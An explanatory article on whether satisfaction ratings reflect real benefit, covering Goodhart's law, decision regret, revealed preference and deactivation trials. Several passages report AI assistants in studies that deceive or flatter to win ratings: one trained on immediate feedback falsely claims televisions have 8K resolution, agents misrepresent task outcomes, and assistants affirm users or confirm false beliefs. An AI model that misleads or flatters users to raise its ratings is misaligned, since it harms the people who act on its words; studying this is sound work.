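# Checking reported satisfaction against behaviour and objective outcomes

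## What does a satisfaction score measure, and how can it rise without benefit?

Reported satisfaction is what people say about how good something was for them, for example in a hospital's patient survey, a star rating in an online shop, or a thumbs-up on an AI assistant's answer. The scores cost little and arrive quickly, and on some questions, such as whether a nurse was kind, nobody knows better than the person answering. But organisations also use the scores to judge whether a treatment, adviser or product did people any good, which is a harder question. Researchers in medicine, education, finance and computing have often found other evidence that conflicts with the scores.

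Real benefit is how much better off a person is than they would have been with the alternative. "Better off" needs a standard, such as pain, money, exam marks or a finished task, and a person can gain by one standard and lose by another. The alternative, or counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same person without the thing being judged, and a rater seldom sees it. A patient whose back pain clears up in the week after an appointment knows that the pain went but can only guess whether it would have gone anyway. Researchers estimate the counterfactual by giving some people the treatment and others something else, ideally at random.

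A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. A satisfaction score becomes a proxy when a manager treats it as evidence of benefit. To test the proxy, researchers use a cross-check, which is a second measure obtained in a different way. A divergence occurs when the two measures move in opposite directions or only one of them moves, but it does not show which measure is wrong.

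### The parts of a rating

Suppose someone gives an AI assistant four stars out of five. Some of that reflects real benefit, so far as the person could see it: the form went through, the recipe worked. Some of it reflects appeal, meaning the tone, confidence and attention that make an exchange pleasant whatever comes of it. Prior expectation matters too, since the same answer can delight someone who expected nothing and annoy someone who expected an expert. And people differ in their reporting habits. Some give five stars unless something went badly wrong, some never give five, and plenty never answer at all. (Ordinary measurement error, such as a slip of the finger, comes on top.)

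Satisfaction scores can largely reflect benefit. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of spoken AI assistants, found a correlation of 0.87 between overall satisfaction and the share of verifiable task steps the assistant completed, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. But one assistant that completed 64.1% of the steps averaged 4.27 on a six-point satisfaction scale, while another that completed 61.2% averaged 4.43. The researchers attribute such reversals to how natural and responsive the conversation was and how much effort it seemed to take. This reversal is small, but companies often have to choose between products that differ only slightly.

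*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for cooking and DIY. Users who finished their task gave the highest ratings, 4.17 on average. Outside annotators who rated conversations from the record agreed fairly well with one another (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means that two raters put everything in the same order) but poorly with the users (0.24). Users knew things about their situation that the annotators did not, but they also had their own habits in using the scale, and the figures do not show how much each contributed to the gap.

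Raters can reward only the benefit they can see, which is sometimes very little. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, examined customer-service conversations for a fictional airline and shop, in which one AI system played the customer and another the agent. A check, mostly an automatic one against the database, determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed. A blind panel of three people then rated 150 of the conversations. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated satisfactory (five or more out of seven), compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating did not predict success. The panel also rated respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings predicted success any better. Among the deliberately degraded versions, a conversation that broke off in the middle of the task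 got the highest human rating, 4.6 out of seven.

These raters read simulated conversations and had no refund at stake, whereas a real customer would eventually notice a missing refund. This limits how far the result applies to customers, though it fits well with a satisfaction survey that appears as soon as a chat closes. Accuracy also depended heavily on what the evaluator could see. One AI judge read the whole record, including the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of the whole pool.

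A related pattern appeared among real learners in *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which 123 people worked on competition mathematics with an AI tutor and were tested before and after. Those who rated the quality of the interaction higher tended to gain slightly less knowledge (a rank correlation of −0.27). The measured gains were small throughout, and the relation nearly disappeared among the most advanced learners, so the result is weak evidence that pleasant tutoring does harm, though it is better evidence that the rating could not replace the test as a measure of learning.

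Ratings can also understate a tool's benefit. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 297 people wrote business briefs with AI help. About half used an interface that made them spell out their goals and break the task into parts before the AI drafted anything. They wrote better briefs, according to both an AI judge and human raters who read a sample, but rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. Whether their ratings were mistaken depends on the standard. They spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, against 16 for the others, and someone who values the time more than the quality had a fair reason to give the tool a lower rating.

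### Goodhart's law

A satisfaction score becomes a less reliable measure once somebody tries to raise it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, with monetary policy in mind, that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from there through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

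Suppose a company builds twenty versions of an assistant, shows each to a share of its users and keeps the one with the highest ratings. Making the assistant right more often may take months of engineering, while making it warmer or more confident may take an afternoon of editing its instructions. Both changes raise ratings, so even if nobody cheats, selection favours whatever raises them with the least effort. Developers who train an AI system directly on predicted human ratings apply the same pressure far more intensely.

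When a version scores well above average, only part of its lead is likely to come from real benefit. Suppose that benefit and everything else in the score vary independently between versions, each following a bell curve with the same spread. If a version scores ten points above average, then on average five of those points come from benefit. If the spread of everything else is three times that of benefit, only one point does. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this kind of failure, called regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

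On these assumptions the company still gains something by picking the top scorer. The choice could do harm if the changes that add appeal also reduce benefit, as when an assistant stops admitting doubt or asking tiresome but necessary questions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formally distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values, with frequent extremes making harm more likely.

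### An example with 1,000 users

A statistic can look healthy despite this kind of harm. In an invented example, a company tests two versions of an assistant on 1,000 users each and also finds out which users succeeded at the task they came with.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 760 |
| of whom succeeded | 560 (80%) | 540 (71%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 240 |
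| of whom succeeded | 60 (20%) | 40 (17%) |
| Satisfaction rate | 70% | 76% |
| Success rate | 62% | 58% |

Version B raises satisfaction to 76%, but success falls to 58%, even though satisfied users succeed far more often than dissatisfied ones in both versions. An analyst who looked only at version A would find a correlation of about 0.57 between satisfaction and success, and might well conclude that the rating was a sound measure. If 80% of satisfied users succeed and 20% of the rest do, the analyst could forecast that raising satisfaction to 76% would raise success to about 66%.

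The forecast fails because it wrongly assumes that the newly satisfied users will resemble those who were satisfied before. Version B has 80 more users who failed but were satisfied (220 against 140), and fewer users in each of the other three groups. Satisfaction and success are still correlated within version B, at about 0.47, so even a new check of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

A correlation across users therefore does not show that raising the score raises the benefit. The two go together because success makes people satisfied, but a company can also raise satisfaction in ways that leave success unchanged or reduce it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the law's failures into four mechanisms and calls this one causal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the link between proxy and goal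 is not causal in such cases, so intervening on the proxy may not move the goal, just as holding a match to a thermometer does not warm the room. The comparison of 62% with 58% does bear on the company's decision, provided that users were randomly assigned to versions.

Measuring the real benefit also requires comparing those two figures with how many users would succeed with no assistant. If 500 of every 1,000 users would have succeeded unaided, version A adds 120 successes and version B adds 80. The change from A to B therefore removes a third of the benefit, a loss that no user in either group could have reported.

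The example doesn't show how often real products behave like version B. But Bodhwani and colleagues' results give a reason to worry about comparisons between products of similar quality. Across 25 AI agents of widely differing quality, their AI judge with access to the full record put the agents in nearly the same order as the true success rates did (a rank correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, as with versions A and B, which are four points apart, the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time.

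### Six kinds of cross-check

Researchers have tested satisfaction scores against six main kinds of evidence.

| Cross-check | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Whether people still approve once the consequences have arrived | Consequences that they never learn of, and alternatives that they never tried |
| Later choices | Whether people return, pay again or pick the same thing when they are free to leave | Habit, and the lack of anywhere better to go |
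| Task success | Whether the person got the result that they asked for | Needs outside the definition of the task, and whether the person would have managed alone |
| Health and financial outcomes | Changes in what people ultimately care about, such as survival or returns after fees | Comfort and reassurance; other causes also move these outcomes, often slowly |
| Expert judgement | Errors that a layperson cannot detect | The person's own aims and circumstances, and the experts' own mistakes |
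| Blinded comparison | How much of the effect remains when people cannot tell which version they got | Benefits that depend on knowing, and anything outside the trial's chosen measures |

Each of these cross-checks is also a proxy subject to Goodhart's law, and combining several into one metric does not remove the problem. Task success, the check AI developers rely on most, can itself be the faulty measure. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents operated a computer for simulated users with differing habits and preferences, and task success did not always match user satisfaction. Some fully successful tasks left the user dissatisfied, and some failed tasks looked finished because the agent had either rightly stopped or misrepresented the outcome. In the second case, a satisfied user would have been misled.

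*PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores whether an assistant completes the task separately from whether it helps in the way the user asked. Its self-doubting users, who want the assistant to check a questioned fact against the account or order record, had the highest average task score of any group (78.7) and the lowest average score for having their needs met (37.1). On one task, an assistant earned credit for the result but none for meeting the user's needs, while another asked the user to confirm before completing the same task and earned full credit on both. AI systems played these users, so the results show a gap between two ways of scoring but are weak evidence of how people would feel.

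## Do people still approve once they have seen the consequences?

Someone who rates a piece of advice on receiving it has to guess how things will turn out. Researchers can test that rating by asking again after the person has sent the message, had the operation or unpacked the television. They can ask for a new rating of the same thing, or ask whether the person regrets the decision. The later answer is still reported satisfaction, from a person with the same reporting habits, but that person now knows more. If approval falls sharply, the early rating rested on expectations that the outcome didn't meet.

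### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers mostly measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, which distributes the scale, defines regret on its *Decision Regret Scale* page as distress or remorse after a healthcare decision. Patients rate how much they agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that the choice did them a lot of harm, and that the decision was wise.

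Each answer runs from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Scorers reverse the regret and harm statements so that a higher number always means more regret. They then subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25 and average the five results, which gives a score from 0 to 100. (Anyone who scores the scale from PhenX Toolkit's *Data Collection Worksheet*, part of a catalogue of standard research measures, should take care: its instructions omit the reversal and call for a sum, which could reach 500.)

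*Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* classifies a score above 25 as high regret. A patient who agrees, but not strongly, with the three favourable statements and disagrees, but not strongly, with the two unfavourable ones scores exactly 25. Changing one of those answers to neutral raises the score to 30, and five neutral answers give 50. The "high regret" group can therefore include people who still think, on balance, that they chose well.

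Regret scores vary widely between settings. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, patients averaged 11.7 and 43% reported no regret. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* reports an average of 23.6, with 39% of patients above 25. Among 1,373 Canadians with chronic pain, *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average of 28.8, with half above 25. The Canadians were answering about the most difficult decision they had faced, and someone whose pain persists may regret whichever option they took, so these figures are not a ranking of the care.

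A regret score also can't show how far a first impression misled someone, because that requires two ratings from the same person. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings in an experiment on how developers train AI assistants.

### Why immediate ratings reward promising answers

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Liang and colleagues considered assistants that give advice, where the benefit depends on what the user does next and what comes of it. A rater who judges the conversation as it ends has to predict both, largely from what the assistant has said. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by raising false hopes. The researchers call the second result "positive illusion",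 in which the model invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out bad ones.

Their formal account separates two quantities. Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let *s* be the state of the world, including whether the television really has the resolution the user wants. EU(*s*, *z*) is the benefit that a user in state of mind *z* can expect in world *s*. Then:

- foresight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the worlds that the user, given *z*, believes in;
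- hindsight value = the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over worlds drawn from a model that never saw the conversation.

The user's state of mind affects both the foresight value and the hindsight value, because it determines what the user buys. In the foresight value, it also determines the world in which the purchase is scored, so a false claim about a television's resolution persuades the user to buy it and then makes the purchase look like a success. In the hindsight value, the claim still persuades the user to buy, but it no longer makes the purchase look like a success, because the purchase is scored in a world where the television lacks the claimed resolution.

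### Adding the outcome before the rating

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full table of features, but the customer could not.

They scored the outcome with a measure they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who pays £1,000 when £800 would have been enough scores 0.8. If no television in the shop has the feature, an honest assistant leaves the customer with 0, while a dishonest one leaves them with −1 but temporarily happier.

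No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, the rater and the world, and smaller Llama models played the assistant. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The simulated customer asks the assistant about the options.
2. The customer picks one of them, or none.
3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the required feature.
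4. The simulated rater compares two such episodes and prefers one.
5. The training algorithm shifts the assistant towards the preferred kind of episode.

The ordinary version leaves out the third step. The researchers call the full version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

Satisfaction rose steadily while the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, but true utility fell below zero. Both rose when it was trained on hindsight feedback. In one exchange, a customer required 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

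The world model can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes give the assistant no incentive to deceive, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can change them. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee good advice. If the world model wrongly predicted which laptops last, the assistant would still learn to recommend the wrong ones.

### The same test with human shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and spread them evenly over ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the hindsight-trained one. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return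 it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the item) | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that collected only the data in the first row would have judged the two assistants equally good, or slightly preferred the one that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

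The study also gives companies reason to doubt that they can validate a rating once and then rely on it. Among users of the hindsight-trained assistant, immediate satisfaction correlated with true utility (p = 0.0005, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a relation). Among users of the other assistant, the researchers found no significant correlation (p = 0.47), though with about a hundred people per assistant they could have missed a weak one. Still, the same question, put to similar people, was informative for one assistant and apparently useless for the other, which had been trained to raise the rating. The invented versions A and B showed a milder form of this problem earlier.

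The setting suited the method because participants spent no money of their own, a single assigned requirement decided whether a purchase was good, and buyers got a clear outcome within minutes. But participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant wrongly talked out of a suitable television had no reason to lower their rating.

### Ratings of real conversations

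Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in real use of Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. AI classifiers graded conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, an assistant creates this risk when it confirms a user's theory of persecution or writes all of a user's romantic messages. On a validation set, over 95% of the classifiers' grades fell within one severity level of a human's. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

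The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of risk and consistent across subject areas.

The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had actually occurred, and found that ratings differed by type of harm. Where users had made value judgements or taken actions that they seemed to disown, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent messages drafted by the assistant to partners, former partners or relatives, and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". But where users had come to believe something false, ratings were above average. In a cluster of similar size, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy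 theories and acted on them. Some lost money or relationships, but most users in the cluster still believed the theory and expressed no regret.

The low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifiers identified those cases largely by expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. We also can't infer from these ratings what share of users who follow a script come to regret it, because a study of single conversations misses anyone who regrets a message and never returns to the chat.

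The ratings are also limited because each thumbs rating applies to the whole conversation, and people who click may differ from those who don't. More seriously, the study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply to the same request. People who ask for a moral verdict on their partner may be generous raters, or may value a direct answer for reasons of their own. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

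Training on human preferences does not necessarily make matters worse. The same team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model (a model trained to predict which answers people favour) to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for the replies it favoured had little effect on the rate of disempowering ones. That result is milder than the decline Liang and colleagues produced. However, this preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and the grader that classified the replies was noisy.

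### A month of friendly conversation

Some consequences take weeks to build up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user by adding or subtracting a steering vector, which is a pattern in the model's internal activity. They used five strengths, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences of their own.

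Relationship-seeking AI raised people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points compared with relationship-avoiding versions, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. Its lead in engagingness also fell, from 11 points on a 100-point scale at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

After the month, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in psychosocial health. They measured it with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and combined the answers into an emotional and a social score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit. (Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, of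 personal advice from AI, that also found no lasting gain in well-being.)

Asking people again helped here, since the early ratings had overstated how appealing the warm versions would remain. But even the later ratings favoured them, and their users were no healthier for it. The wording of the question also mattered, as participants rated the warm and cold versions equally *helpful* throughout the month. People seem to have been able to distinguish how pleasant the AI was from how helpful it was when asked about each separately.

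Attachment grew at the same time. People who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for future AI companionship. Across all the groups, 23% of participants came to like the AI less while feeling more distress at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. Such users may well keep coming back, but that would be weak evidence that the AI does them good.

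The trial compared kinds of AI, so it can't show whether any of them is better than having no AI. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers suggest that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, but note that they did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

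### When regret misleads

A later rating is better informed only if people have seen some consequences by then. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days, and found that people thought it more useful over that time. Five days is a short time for advice about setting boundaries or repairing a friendship to prove right or wrong, so the rise may reflect growing familiarity more than any result. Regret about what participants had shared or decided in the study did not differ between a personalised AI and an ordinary one, but this is also hard to interpret after such a short time.

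Outcomes may depend a good deal on luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their results. Participants judged the thinking behind a decision to be better when it had turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. The participants whom the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their judgment, but it did anyway. Patients and customers have even more reason to do this when they rate their own decisions. A patient may regret the best available operation after a rare complication, or praise a reckless surgeon after a lucky recovery.

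A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but only when the luck is independent from one person to the next. Suppose one surgeon's operations succeed 90% of the time and another's 70%, and that patients regret the operation exactly when it fails. If each surgeon has ten patients, there is a 19% chance that the better surgeon will have at least as many regretful patients as the worse one. With hundreds of patients each, the chance is negligible. But if a financial adviser puts a thousand clients into the same risky share and it triples, their satisfaction reflects a single lucky bet.

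The shopping experiment avoided this difficulty because a television's resolution was fixed before anyone bought it, and the assistant had the answer in its table. Hindsight therefore revealed a false statement. In medicine or investment, outcomes depend on both judgement and chance, and a person who regrets a decision can't easily separate the two.

People also have a motive to judge their own choices kindly. Regret is unpleasant and people avoid it if they can, according to a definition by Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb cited in *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* adds that regret, unlike disappointment, tends to involve self-blame. So the 43% of primary care patients with a score of zero may have decided well, or may have come to accept whatever they decided, and we can't tell which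 from the scale alone. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had little reason to defend their choices, because they had neither set the requirement nor paid for the item. Real customers who had boasted about a purchase to their friends might return it less readily.

The more basic problem is that people have to guess what would have happened had they chosen differently. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes regret as realising or imagining that a different choice would have turned out better. People can guess wrong in either direction. A patient with persistent pain may wrongly believe that the other treatment would have worked, while one whose back pain would have cleared up anyway sees nothing to regret. The users who went on believing a conspiracy theory are an extreme case, because they would have had to find out it was false before they could regret believing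 it.

Waiting longer can reveal more consequences, but it doesn't show people what things would be like without the product or service they are judging. If they use it every day, researchers can sometimes provide that comparison by paying some users to go without it for a few weeks and then asking them again whether they approve.

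## Do people's later choices agree with their ratings?

Giving a rating takes almost no effort and has few consequences for the rater, while leaving a job or paying for another year of a service is a bigger decision. Many researchers, especially economists, therefore trust what people do more than what they say. They check ratings by seeing whether people come back to a product, quit it, switch to a rival, pay for it, or act on the advice they got.

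The check depends on the assumption, which economists call revealed preference, that someone who could have had either of two things is better off with the one they took. If that holds, a choice is evidence of real benefit, because choosing involves comparing a thing with its alternative. The assumption requires that people know how each option will affect them, that they act on that knowledge, and that the option they turned down was really open to them.

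### Where ratings and choices agree

Clark (2001), in *What really matters in a job*, used the first seven rounds of the British Household Panel Survey, which follows the same people over time. Workers who reported lower job satisfaction were more likely to resign later, even after he allowed for wages, hours and other features of the worker and the job.

Clark also found that dissatisfied union members were just as likely to quit as dissatisfied non-members. This suggests that members were not simply complaining more to press their case with employers. If that were the main reason for their low scores, dissatisfaction should have led to fewer resignations among them than among non-members.

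Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, extended the test to homes, partners and health, using decades of survey data from Britain, Germany and Australia. The lower people's satisfaction scores were in one year, the more likely they were to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital in the next, and in most cases the relation was close to a straight line.

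They then compared the single score with a set of facts about each person, including income, employment, education and family size. The score predicted the next year's events better in 9 of 12 comparisons. The margins were mostly small. For British job changes, a model using the score explained 4.4% of the variation and a model using the facts explained 2.0%, but for German house moves the figures were 9.1% and 8.9%.

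Their method also avoids much of the problem that people use the rating scale differently, because it compares each person's score with their own scores in other years. Someone who always answers nine does not count as happier than someone who always answers six.

Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge that hospital stays are a poor example of choice, since a doctor or relative often decides. A resignation confirms that the worker was unhappy with the job, but not that leaving was a good idea. An employee who wrongly believes that his manager is plotting against him will give the job a low score and then resign, so his choice will agree with his rating even though both are based on a mistake.

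Ratings of jobs, homes and marriages are also more likely to agree with later choices, because people live with these things every day and leaving is hard enough that most people think first. Someone watching short videos on a phone knows much less about how the habit affects them, and can keep watching with a swipe.

### Why more use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping the host will take it away.

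Their model divides the user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits usually go, but it can decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self loses interest. The researchers treat the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants.

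Four quantities determine how a visit turns out:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it still wants more;
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one item takes;
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another;
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call moreishness.

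The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those wastes *W*. Adding the two parts together gives:

- average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would fall below zero, the user stays away. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1 throughout.

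| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If visits lengthen from 5 items to 10, a platform cannot tell from that alone whether their value to the user has doubled or disappeared. In the last row, the user quits, although every earlier increase in moreishness had raised use. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the most use gives the user zero value.

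They accept that use can sometimes be a good guide to value. When moreish items are also more enjoyable, use and value can rise together up to a point, and heavy use may well be a good sign for content that is more like salad than chips. The problem doesn't depend on greed, since the platform in the model wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong by treating use as a measure of value, as real platforms do when they rank posts by clicks and watch time.

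In the model, opening the app is better evidence than staying on it, because the reflective self controls the first decision but often not the second. The model leaves out that people also open apps out of habit.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, observed a similar conflict in 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. They said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the researchers asked them to assemble a feed for an imaginary person, they produced feeds that they found more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The researchers included only people with this conflict, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

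### Paying people to go without

If daily use reflects real benefit, people should be worse off when they lose the product. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this by randomly choosing some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users' reported well-being rose. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

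The researchers also measured how much people valued Facebook. The usual method for a free product is to find the lowest payment for which someone would give it up. If a user asks $50 to go without it for a month, an economist would normally put the month's benefit at $50. After four weeks without Facebook, people valued it less than before and used it much less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues suggest that such prices may overstate how much the product benefits people.

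The reason the valuations fell is less clear. Users may have discovered that they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or the break may have weakened a habit, making Facebook worth less to them. In either case, their first valuation was a poor measure of benefit. But a valuation can also include things that a well-being questionnaire doesn't cover, such as keeping up with the news, so the two measures could differ without either being wrong. Participants also knew whether they had given up Facebook, and those who expected to feel better without it may have reported feeling better for that reason.

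*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most used it mainly for productivity, and few used it for company. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services.

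Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference remained two weeks after the trial ended. The group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. The difference between the groups in time spent socialising grew steadily in the two-week group's favour, although the average difference over the whole period could have been due to chance. In written answers, some described asking a friend, relative or colleague a question they would normally have asked an AI, but 42% of the answers described little or no change in their social lives.

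The effects were small and limited to social life, with no significant change in mood or broader well-being. The trial also provides little evidence on whether ChatGPT is worth having overall. Working time did not change significantly, but the researchers did not measure work quality, and someone could reasonably accept slightly more loneliness in exchange for better work.

Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded the users who valued it most. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, which could bias the comparison if the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results.

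Their follow-up also shows why it helps to record choices instead of asking about them. Two weeks after the trial, people who had given up AI for longer reported less AI use than the others. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, so the sample may have been too small to detect a real but modest difference.

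### Choosing an adviser and acting on the advice

Someone may praise advice and then ignore it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants a lottery ticket for £97 and asked how much of any winnings they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest answered without discussing it. The researchers promised to carry out the winners' decisions, so the answers involved real money.

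People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisers for trustworthiness, quality of advice and how convincing it was. Yet the advice apparently had little effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

One possible explanation, based on the study's transcripts, is that people were praising an adviser who mostly supported what they already intended. The AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the AI directly how much to give, it donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the other person, and the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

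The result does not prove that the advice was useless. There is no correct amount to give to charity, and a conversation could help someone feel sure of a decision without changing it. The evidence that AI advice had no effect on donations, compared with no advice, is also fairly weak. The researchers calculated that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The human advisers were strangers who typed an average of 65 words, against the AI's 525, so the ratings do not show that people prefer an AI to a good human adviser.

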